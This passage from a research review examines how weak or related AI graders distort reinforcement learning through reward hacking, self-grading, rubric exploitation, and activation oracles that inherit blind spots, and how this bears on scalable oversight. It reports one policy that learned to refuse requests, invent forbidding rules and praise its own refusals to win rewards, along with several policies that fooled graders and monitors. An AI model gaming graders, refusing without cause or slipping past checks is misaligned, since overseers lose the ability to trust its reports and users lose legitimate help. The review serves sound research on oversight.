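Frontier models showed the same pattern on real facts. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time. When checking proposed scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones, for an AUC of 0.84. The gap between stating and checking an answer depended on how much had been written about the subject. The models could do neither for poorly covered facts and both for well-covered ones. A grader can therefore recognise more than it can produce, which raises Dietz's ceiling, but it still can't judge facts it has barely encountered.

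The two studies probably reached different results about facts because they used different wrong answers. Song's models checked their own answers, so they were likely to accept their own mistakes. Davidson and colleagues supplied wrong answers that the models had not written. If this explains the difference, the ease of checking helps a grader most when the policy makes mistakes that the grader would not.

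Greater capability had mixed effects in Davidson's experiments. In the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 families, the smaller models were further behind the largest at rejecting wrong statements than at accepting right ones. More reasoning didn't meaningfully improve overall checking accuracy, and it made the GPT-5.4 models accept more statements, both right and wrong.

Davidson and colleagues also found that near misses were harder to reject. They asked models whether a given song had held a given position in the US charts in a particular week. The models rejected a random song from the top ten more reliably than one that had held that position a week earlier or later. A stronger policy is likely to make more near misses of this kind, so some of the advantage of checking over solving will probably disappear as policies improve.

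## What weak discrimination does to reward modelling

When a grader misjudges a few answers on a benchmark, the reported score is slightly off. In training, the same mistakes do more damage, because the policy changes in response to them.

### From scores to updates

Reinforcement learning for language models usually depends on how the answers to one prompt compare with each other. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, the grader scores each one, and the algorithm calculates each answer's advantage:

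advantage = (reward − group mean)/group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and larger advantages in either direction cause larger changes. A grader's severity has no effect, since adding a point to every reward leaves every advantage the same.

If a grader gives all eight answers in a group a score of 8, every reward equals the group mean. Every advantage is then zero, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt, even if some answers were much better than others.

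Suppose seven answers get an 8 and one gets a 9. The mean is 8.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the advantages are −0.38 for the seven and +2.65 for the one. If the extra point reflects a real difference, this is what the developer wants. If it came from random sampling, the policy gets an equally strong push towards an answer that is no better than the rest. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference, so a 10 among seven 2s would produce the same advantages.

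Score compression can therefore leave a prompt with no training signal or turn noise into a strong one. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoid most exact ties by using the grader's probability-weighted average score as the reward. But GRPO magnifies the small gaps that remain, so this helps only if those gaps reflect differences in quality.

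Pass-or-fail rewards work the same way. If all eight answers to a hard question are wrong and the grader passes one, that answer gets the +2.65. Over many prompts, a right answer gets an average reward of T, the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and a wrong answer gets F, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The push towards right answers therefore depends on T − F.

### Accurate graders that teach slowly

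AUC and pairwise accuracy depend only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the gaps between them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure these gaps by reward variance, the variance of the rewards for the answers a policy is likely to give to a prompt. They prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to 1/variance^(1/3), so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles it.

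This is because the algorithm learns by comparing likely answers. When their rewards are nearly equal, the gradient (the direction and size of the update) is close to zero, and Razin and colleagues show that it cannot grow quickly either. Even a reward model that ranks every possible answer correctly could train the policy extremely slowly, if it gave almost the same reward to every answer the policy was likely to write. Training could be faster with a reward model that gets nearly every pair wrong but gives one excellent answer a much higher reward than the rest.

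Reward variance also depends on the policy, so no reward model is best for training every policy. A grader that scores all good answers alike can still help train a weak policy, but it provides very little training signal for a strong one.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on its preferences and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The sixth was therefore perfectly accurate, but its variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy improved much more slowly with the sixth than with less accurate reward models. After one pass through the data, the policy's true improvement correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. For the first couple of passes,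 one of the imperfect reward models worked better than ArmoRM's unaltered scores. With longer training, gains from the imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

These correlations come from a handful of reward models, including one built to have extremely low variance. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared reward models with the results of training on them and found that accuracy measures predicted those results best. Both findings can be right if ordinary reward models seldom have variance that low. The main experiments also used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does, so it should restore much of the spread between compressed scores, though it can't separate tied ones.

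### How training finds a grader's mistakes

Slow learning only wastes computing power, but a policy can also learn the wrong thing, so that its reward keeps rising while the quality of its answers stalls or falls. Researchers call this reward hacking or reward over-optimisation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Noise varies between answers and tends to cancel out over many samples, but a bias, such as a preference for long answers, consistently rewards the same feature.

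False acceptances that follow a pattern act like a bias. If the grader passes a certain kind of wrong answer, training makes the policy produce more of them, the grader passes more of them, and training reinforces them again. This can happen without the policy representing the grader or intending to deceive it.

However, the policy has to write such an answer before training can reinforce it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) included a grader built to accept any answer without the usual box around the final result. A policy seeded with unboxed answers began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after about 300 of them had passed. An unseeded policy wrote only five unboxed answers in 76,800 samples and never exploited the flaw. Even a serious flaw can therefore be harmless if the policy rarely writes the answers that exploit it.

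Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of human judgement and labelled the training data for smaller reward models, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised policies against the smaller ones. The large model's score, called the gold reward, first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed

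gold reward = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from where they started. The gold reward peaks when log d = α/β − 1. Larger reward models had a smaller β and about the same α, so the policy could improve for longer and reach a higher peak. When Gao and colleagues replaced a policy of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the peak came at almost the same distance, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model sooner.

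They also worked out what noise alone would do. If the score is quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, then the real share of any gain in score is

Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(noise))

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the quality of a policy's answers has a standard deviation of 2, 80% of the gain is real. If a better policy's answers are more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5, only 20% is real, even though the grader is just as noisy. Noise alone would slow the gold reward's rise but never reverse it. The declines that Gao and colleagues observed must therefore have another cause, such as biases that grow as the policy's answers become more unusual.

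### Do stronger graders hold up better?

Recent experiments with prompted graders mostly agree with Gao's result on size. Wang (*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, 2026) trained small Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics with GRPO. The only reward was a fixed grader's judgement of whether a solution was correct, made without a reference answer or written reasoning. Wang set each grader's pass mark so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions at the start of training. The table shows results for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy that started at 33% accuracy.

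| Grader | AUC at the start | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
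| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within each family, trained policies fooled the larger grader less. Over all 12 combinations of grader and policy, a higher starting AUC went with less hacking (a correlation of −0.69, with a wide 95% interval of −0.94 to −0.14). Hacking seemed to depend more on how good the grader was than on its lead over the policy, but Wang says that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two effects.

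The false acceptance rate tripled even with the best of these graders. The wrong answers it accepted contained ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. In one, a policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. No combination raised accuracy by a detectable amount. With correct labels as the reward, the larger policy (1.5 billion parameters) gained 5.4 points, so the grader's errors prevented a real improvement in that policy. The smaller policy gained little even from correct labels.

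*RLSR* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Policies quickly learned to exploit small graders with misleading calculations and formatting, but not GPT-4o. The paper suggests that graders might become reliable faster than policies learn to exploit them, at least in formal reasoning.

For open-ended writing, Liu and colleagues found that a more capable grader can make hacking harder to notice. They trained Qwen3 graders to imitate the scores of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, used the graders to train policies, and then checked the policies with gpt-oss-120b itself. When the graders scored without reasoning, larger graders delayed hacking and led to a higher peak score, but all the policies were hacking severely by the end. When the graders reasoned first, the policies also earned very high scores from gpt-oss-120b.

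Those marks were undeserved. A Llama policy with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse the user's request, invent a rule that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal. It did this consistently across the 100 outputs the researchers read. Changing gpt-oss-120b's prompt to target the trick didn't help. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, preferred this policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

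Agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training did little to predict these results. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning grader scored 87.8 out of 100 for agreement, slightly above the 85.9 of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader used to train the Llama policy. A developer who checked the results only with a stronger grader would have concluded that the reasoning grader had solved the problem.

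### Combining reward models

A common defence is to train several reward models and average their scores, so that a policy has to exploit errors in most of them at once. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how different the reward models need to be. They pretrained five T5 models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuned each five times on the same preference data. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary data, but they disagreed about answers from policies trained with one of them. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the one used to train the policy overrated the answers it scored highly more than the other reward models did.

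Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs therefore worked better than ensembles that shared one run. When the researchers used the largest of these reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries, the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy 90.0% of the time with an ensemble from five pretraining runs, 87.3% with an ensemble from one run and 85.3% with a single reward model. But the reward models in every ensemble still shared some errors. In one test, about 8% of the answers in the training data were lists, but after training with an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries also doubled in length.

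*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. Adding members to an ensemble brings the policy closer to the one produced by training on the members' average reward. Independent errors cancel out in that average, but any bias the members share remains.

Graders from three model families can share a bias too. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a Qwen3 policy on mathematics with a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma graders that accepted an answer only if all three did. The panel accepted 41% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 73% after, while the policy's accuracy did not change. A larger Qwen grader not used in training accepted 56% of the wrong answers before and 85% after, so the policy had learned errors that graders in general tend to miss.

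### Models that grade themselves

In self-rewarding training, one model writes several answers to each prompt and scores them. DPO then makes the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. The improved model writes and scores the next round of answers.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that this loop loses its training signal. Over four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B, the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank by a factor of nine. The DPO update depends on the difference between two gradients, one for each answer, and Wang and colleagues prove that this difference shrinks to zero as the model's internal representations of the two answers converge. They attribute the convergence to a loss of variety in the model's answers. Weaker discrimination could also shrink the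 measured gap, since a grader that chose at random would leave no average difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers.

Their remedy draws bad examples from the initial model's answers and some good examples from a temporary model trained one step ahead. With the same amount of computation, this raised Llama's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 chat benchmark from 19.7% to 29.4%. The current model still does the grading, so the method preserves the contrast between answers but doesn't correct the grader's biases.

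Those biases can come to dominate training when a model grades its own answers. Zhou had a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters grade and train on its own mathematics answers. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of them, up from 72%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Its T − F fell from 0.31 to 0.06, so its verdicts barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A control run that rewarded exact matches with the true answer showed no such inflation.

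Accuracy was this low because Zhou made the policy answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. With reasoning allowed, the policy was right 84% of the time, and its pass rate was about 9 points higher than its accuracy. This gap cannot exceed the policy's error rate, so self-grading is most dangerous on tasks that the policy often gets wrong.

Without a grader, a model can reward itself by treating its own most common answer as correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of training makes the policy converge on its most probable answer, even if that answer is wrong.

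### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one overall score with a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the grader marks as met. This gives finer rewards than a single whole number. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well rubric rewards resist hacking by training Qwen2.5 policies on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini was the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B was the strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results.

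At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the grader that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the strong grader kept improving. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, such as passing an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

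A grader that applies a rubric correctly can still reward worse answers. In medicine, when the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the policy trained with the strong grader to the original model on 86% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model on 78%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and only 9% was on faults such as false claims.

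Some developers take the rubric grader from the policy's own family, and DeepSeek-V4 uses the policy itself. There is little direct evidence on whether this makes reward hacking worse. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared possible graders on Qwen2.5-7B's answers, the only Qwen model among the five listed was by far the most lenient. It credited criteria that the panel rejected in 37% of its medical judgements, compared with 5% for GPT-OSS-120B. But they did not test it on another family's answers, so it may be lenient regardless of which model wrote them.

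Changing the rubric during training makes it somewhat harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every step, so the policy can't rely on the same criteria each time. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria raised the scores a stronger grader gave on new benchmarks by up to 3% in medicine and 7% on research questions. Other methods write new criteria as training goes on, but *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that these respond only to behaviour the policy has already shown.

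### Older graders and other families

A developer could keep the previous generation's model as the grader, which prevents the grader from changing along with the policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A fixed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite graded mathematics answers from a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy, which was slightly worse than the grader at solving the problems at first but soon overtook it. When the grader's verdict was the only reward for correctness, the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. When the reward was based on the correct answers instead, accuracy peaked at 77.3%. An even weaker grader led to faster reward hacking. An older grader therefore gives a policy some useful training, but it is hard to tell when to stop training without correct answers.

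Graders from other companies seem to share most of the errors that a policy learns to exploit. Zhou had other models grade the self-graded Qwen policy's answers from before and after training.

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | T − F, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the policy's own grader) | 65%, 91% | 0.31, 0.06 |
| Qwen3 14B | 57%, 77% | 0.38, 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48%, 57% | 0.27, 0.08 |
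| Gemma 3 12B | 76%, 92% | 0.21, 0.05 |

Llama accepted the fewest wrong answers after training, but the larger Qwen model still discriminated best. In Wang's experiments, too, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen grader resisted Qwen policies better than Llama and OLMo graders of similar size. Both results suggest that a grader's accuracy matters more than its model family.

A grader from another model family can also work less well for training. Malik and colleagues found that some reward models gave poorer results in reinforcement learning despite doing well on the paper's benchmark and at picking the best of several answers. These models did not match the policy or had been trained on a different set of prompts. The comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

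In Zhou's experiments, changing how the grader worked made more difference than changing its model family. When the Qwen grader had to write its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers. When it was told to recompute the answer but didn't have to commit to one first, it accepted 72%. When the grader solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and its verdict served as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

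However, this grader solved 93% of the problems, while the policy solved about 20% in its restricted format. If both could reason freely, the grader would share more of the policy's remaining mistakes, and Zhou acknowledges that strongly correlated errors would weaken the protection. In a similar test on programming, committing to a solution first helped a grader with 8 billion parameters but made one with 1.7 billion worse, because most of the smaller model's solutions were wrong.

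### Verifiable rewards

Rewards based on known answers or on tests avoid the grader's errors, and in the experiments of Zhou, Wang and Kenton they worked at least as well as any grader. But these rewards don't guarantee that the policy will generalise. Kenton and colleagues found a larger gap between training and validation rewards when the rewards were based on correct answers than when they came from a model grader.

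Even when most prompts have no such check, a few checkable ones may be enough to stabilise training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on its own evaluations improved at first, then lost accuracy sharply as its reward continued to rise. Giving the grader the correct answer on 10% of prompts, or even 1%, prevented the collapse. All the prompts were reasoning problems, so it is unclear whether including checkable mathematics problems would keep a grader reliable on essays.

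Independent checks are also useful for monitoring. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained agents to operate computer programs using several graders, and logged the verdicts of a rule-based check that was not used as a reward in these runs. When the grader was CUAJudge, the agents' pass rate rose by 30.1 points according to CUAJudge but only 5.1 points according to the rule-based check. With the paper's own grader, the figures were 13.7 and 9.5. A developer who looked only at the rewards would have picked the CUAJudge run, which improved less on the rule-based check.

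### Fresh human labels

Preference labels are most useful when they cover the kind of answers the current policy writes. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models with different shares of labels on the policy's own answers. Raising this share from none to all increased accuracy on the policy's answers from 58.7% to 66.0% and doubled the reward variance. It also reduced accuracy on other models' answers from 76.2% to 63.0%, so the reward models that were best for training would have ranked near the bottom on a standard benchmark.

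The number of labels matters too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao's reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Beyond that point, more labels gave better policies and less over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found an explicit law for the effect of reward model size, but not for the effect of data.

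In both experiments, a reward model replaced human labellers, and the labels were collected before training began. The experiments support collecting new labels for each new policy, but they don't show how often to do this as the policy changes. People can have the same weakness as model graders. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on human feedback made false answers more convincing. Labels from people misled by such answers would teach a new reward model to accept them.

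## What common lineage means for scalable oversight

Developers can often catch a bad training grader by comparing its verdicts with a few correct answers. Scalable oversight deals with work for which those answers are hard to get. A grader related to the policy seems especially risky there, and the worry rests on four premises:

1. People defer to model graders where they cannot check the work.
2. The graders able to follow that work often come from the policy's own lineage.
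3. Models of one lineage share more errors than unrelated models do.
4. Those errors pass unnoticed, and people mistake the grader's agreement for confirmation.

If all four claims hold, graders are least likely to report the errors that people most need to know about. Experiments directly test whether related models share errors. Whether graders share the policy's lineage depends mostly on how laboratories build them. The claims about deference and false confirmation depend partly on how people behave, and the evidence for them is indirect.

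### Too much work, or work that is too hard

People may be unable to check work because there is too much of it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that reduce ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy, in small models. The agents proposed far more methods than people could rerun, so a monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code for each one. It approved a method only if the code used no benchmark data, no data distilled from a frontier model and no larger model to generate data.

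This is a fairly safe kind of deference, because someone who doubted the monitor could read a random sample of the code it had approved. If 6% of the approvals were wrong, a sample of 50 would contain at least one mistake about 95% of the time.

Sampling doesn't help if the work is too hard, because the person can't judge the sample either. Chen, Wen and Kirchner cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument that automated researchers are most dangerous on tasks of this kind, where flawed human judgement lets their errors through. Their examples of hard-to-supervise work include scalable oversight itself and getting a model to reveal what it knows.

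### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are hard to judge because nobody yet knows which will succeed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each set of proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

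The researchers found this hard too. Before the discussions, they agreed on 53% of pairs, about as often as chance. After the discussions, they agreed on 68% of judgements that a researcher had marked as strongly confident. The benchmark keeps only confident judgements in which the two scores differ by at least two points. That leaves 92 pairs, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time.

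The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. So on pairs where one researcher had a clear preference, models trail researchers who have discussed the proposals, but the results don't show that a model does worse than a researcher working alone.

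Even a perfect grader would not score 100%, because the labels contain mistakes. If researchers are all equally reliable and their mistakes are independent, 77% agreement means each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect grader would then score 87%, and Fable 5's 60% would mean it chose the better proposal about 64% of the time. But neither proposal may be better in some pairs. Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and attributed 21% of the disagreements to researchers valuing importance, tractability and novelty differently, and 17% to someone misreading a proposal.

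Some of the models' mistakes came from focusing on how well a proposal answered its question, which the rubric told them not to do. In 18 of the 92 pairs, Opus 4.6 had written both proposals in answer to the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs, which implies that it got only about 4 of the 18 right. Guessing would have got about 9 right. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

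TASTE is better evidence that people shouldn't defer to current graders on such work than that they do. But Baig and colleagues did defer somewhat to a model in building it. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 draft proposals for each of 67 questions, over 5,000 in all, and then, with some human review, did most of the filtering down to the 135 that the researchers saw.

The filtering may also have made the benchmark harder for models. If other models judge proposals much as Opus 4.6 does, its filter has already removed the differences they would have detected, leaving those that had little effect on Opus 4.6's judgments. A grader could then score near chance on the proposals that passed the filter and still be useful on the original drafts.

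### Why the scores can't show a decline

TASTE's 92 pairs are too few to prove that graders get worse as models improve, even though some of the strongest models scored near 50%.

If a grader guesses on 92 pairs, its accuracy has a standard error of √(0.25/92), or 5.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about ±10 points. If 19 graders guessed independently, we would expect the best to score about 60% and the worst about 40%. The actual scores ranged from 41% to 60%.

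Comparing two models is harder still. If their errors are unrelated, the interval on the difference between their scores is about ±14 points, so a fall from 55% to 47% could easily be chance. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about 770 pairs. These figures are optimistic because the 92 pairs draw on only 50 proposals, and one proposal can appear in up to ten pairs.

The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is more secure, because the same arithmetic gives an interval of about ±13 points. There is also some evidence that more reasoning effort helped Fable 5. It rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort when comparing two proposals, and from 46% to 58% when scoring them one at a time. None of the other four models tested improved in both formats.

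TASTE is therefore compatible with a modest decline, a modest improvement or no change. But it shows that progress on other tasks has not yet brought a large improvement on this one.

### Research that experiments can score

Models look much better at research when something other than judgement determines whether an idea worked. The agents in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiment trained a small model with each proposed method, and a separate evaluator scored the result on three to five benchmarks. On all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven faults for which 28 experienced researchers had suggested ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea.

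Opus 4.8, the model behind these agents, was among those that scored near chance on TASTE. The two results are consistent, because an agent that can test about 150 methods doesn't need to know in advance which is best. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the best of 150 noisy scores is partly luck, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat the result as a direct comparison between agents and researchers.

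*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently a model chooses experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Here too, each result gave the model a chance to correct a bad guess.

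So these successes provide little evidence about how well a model would grade research that nobody can test. They do narrow the first premise, since people need to defer to a grader's opinion only where no experiment is practical.

### Why the grader is often a relative

Developers don't have to choose a grader from the policy's lineage when the grader reads only text. Several companies make models that can follow advanced work, and TASTE can't distinguish between most of them. But developers have practical reasons to choose a related model. They already have access to it, it may be cheaper, and they don't have to send confidential work to a competitor. OpenAI's code reviewer, DeepSeek-V4's rubric grader and the Opus 4.8 monitor all share an underlying model with the policy they check.

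Capability would force the choice on a laboratory only if its newest model were so far ahead that no outside model could follow its work. Even then, the laboratory could use one of its own older models, though that model might not be able to follow the work either.

Tools that read a model's internal activity are closely related to that model by design. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to read another model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text) and answer questions about them in ordinary language. An activation oracle is usually a fine-tuned copy of the model it examines, or of that model's ancestor, because it must work with the same internal representations.

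### A fixation that the checker inherits

Studies by Kim, Garg and colleagues and by Kohli found that models from the same developer or family shared slightly more errors than unrelated models, which already shared many. Those studies couldn't control which faults a model had inherited. *Activation Oracles significantly underperform without a safe base model* (Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues, 2026) controlled this by implanting the faults.

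They used fourteen versions of OLMo 2, a small open model with about a billion parameters. Seven were fixated on Italian food and seven on military submarines. The seven in each group were trained by different methods to show their fixation equally often. The researchers built one oracle on an Italian-food model, one on a submarine model and one on a model with neither fixation. Each oracle described the fixated models' activations on ordinary prompts, and another language model tried to identify the fixation from those descriptions.

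An oracle doesn't score quality, but it can fail in the same way as a grader, by letting a fault pass. The pattern of failures was clear:

| Oracle built on | Fixation on Italian food | Fixation on submarines |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | Detected | Detected |
| Italian-food model | Mostly missed | Detected |
| Submarine model | Detected | Mostly missed |

Each fixated oracle detected the other fixation about as well as the clean oracle did, so building an oracle on a faulty model did not make it worse in general. The clean oracle detected both fixations, so neither was too obscure to find. Each fixated oracle missed its own fixation even in models that had acquired that fixation through a different training method.

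All three oracles came from the same family as the models they examined, but for any given fixation, two of the three caught it. Whether an oracle caught a fixation depended on whether the model it was built from already had that fault. A model from the same family can therefore be a good checker if it lacks the fault. By the same logic, an unrelated model that had picked up the fault from similar data might be a poor checker, although this experiment didn't test that.

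Fornasiere and colleagues offer a rough explanation. Suppose the activation for a text x is a sum of three parts:

activation = μ + δ(x) + f(x)

Here μ is the model's average activation, δ(x) reflects the topic of the text, and f(x) is the fixation. The training questions are about the text, so the right answer never depends on μ or f(x), and the oracle learns to ignore both. An oracle trained on a clean model never sees f(x), so it doesn't learn to ignore it.

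Something similar could happen to an ordinary grader trained on preferences. If every answer in the training data has the same fault, the fault never affects which answer in a pair people prefer, so the grader doesn't learn from those data to penalise it. This blind spot comes from the data rather than a lack of capability, so a larger grader trained on the same data could have it too.

### Information that the checker has but doesn't report

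Fornasiere and colleagues repeated the test on models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. There were 20 of these models, according to MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026). An oracle built on one of them was worst at finding that model's own word. Even with the other models' words, it tended to do worse than an oracle built on the original Gemma 2 model. All the secret-word models had learned to keep a secret, so the oracles built on them may have inherited some of that general habit.

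*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found the same blind spot in Qwen3-8B with five secret words. A simple classifier could still recover the word from activity inside the failing oracle, so the oracle had picked it up from the activations. The oracle lost the word in the middle and later layers, and it partly recovered when the researchers removed the changes that fine-tuning had made to the middle layers. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle built on a "leaf" model failed to report "leaf" but could still report "moon".

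An oracle built on a model that avoids a word could inherit the avoidance, but inheritance can't fully explain why an oracle misses a fixation. If a model has been trained to bring up Italian food, an oracle that only inherited that habit should mention Italian food too often. The oracle's failure to detect the fixation fits better with the idea that it learned to treat the fixation as background.

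These experiments directly support the third premise for faults that the checker's starting model has, but they are an extreme case. The faults were artificial, the models were small, and Fornasiere and colleagues' oracles started from models that showed the fault at full strength. Faults that develop gradually could have a weaker effect. Neither study compared more capable oracles with less capable ones.

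Activation oracles also have problems unrelated to inheritance. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports that they often seem to succeed by paraphrasing text near the activation they are reading. They performed at or near chance on three tasks where this couldn't help, such as predicting the answer to a sum before the model had written it. An oracle's failure to find something is therefore only weak evidence that it is absent, whatever the oracle's lineage.

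### Mistaking agreement for confirmation

How much a grader's approval should reassure anyone depends on both of its acceptance rates. If a share b of the policy's answers are right, and the grader accepts a share T of right answers and F of wrong ones, then

P(right, given acceptance) = bT/(bT + (1 − b)F)

In the earlier example, a policy is right 90% of the time, and a grader of equal accuracy shares most of its errors. The grader accepts 98% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so its approval raises the chance that an answer is right only from 90% to 93.6%.

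Someone who knew that both models were 90% accurate, and assumed that their errors were unrelated, would greatly underestimate how many accepted answers are wrong. With four options per question, an unrelated grader that accepts only answers that match its own would accept 90% of right answers and 3.3% of wrong ones. On that assumption, 0.4% of accepted answers would be wrong. The true figure is 6.4%, about 16 times as high.

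A grader's errors may not show in its confidence or in its agreement with other graders. The failing oracles in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* were usually confident in their wrong answers, so sending only uncertain cases to a person would have missed most of these errors. In Kohli's panel of nine models, unanimous verdicts were wrong far more often than they would have been if the models' errors were independent.

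None of this evidence shows whether people draw the wrong conclusion from a grader's agreement. Researchers sometimes treat agreement between models as a sign that an answer is correct. Malik and colleagues, for example, kept labels on which two models agreed, though they also had people check some of them. A direct test would show people a policy's answers with verdicts from a related grader and an unrelated one, and measure whether they trust the related grader less. To judge how much less to trust it, people would probably need to know how much its errors overlap with the policy's, and developers rarely have that figure for work without known answers.

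### Critique and debate

Critique is most useful against false alarms, because a person decides whether each criticism is right. In the example above, the grader rejects 2% of correct answers, and a person who reads its criticisms could overrule all of those rejections.

But a critic that rates a wrong answer as correct flags nothing for the person to check. If the person corrects every false alarm, T rises from 98% to 100%, but F stays at 60% because the shared errors were never flagged. The AUC therefore rises only from 0.69 to 0.70.

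However, asking a grader for flaws may yield more information than asking for a verdict. Mistral-Small 3.2's lists of defects contained information that was missing from its nearly constant scores. A grader that accepts an answer on first reading might find the mistake when told to look for one, and critique would then reduce F as well.

Debate goes further by assigning one side to argue against the answer. Two copies of a model may both rate a wrong answer as correct, but the copy told to oppose it still has an incentive to look for weaknesses. If the shared error is a slip in a long calculation, the opponent may well find it, and the person then has to check only that step. Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate reduced reward hacking, which suggests an opponent can help even when a grader's verdict alone isn't enough.

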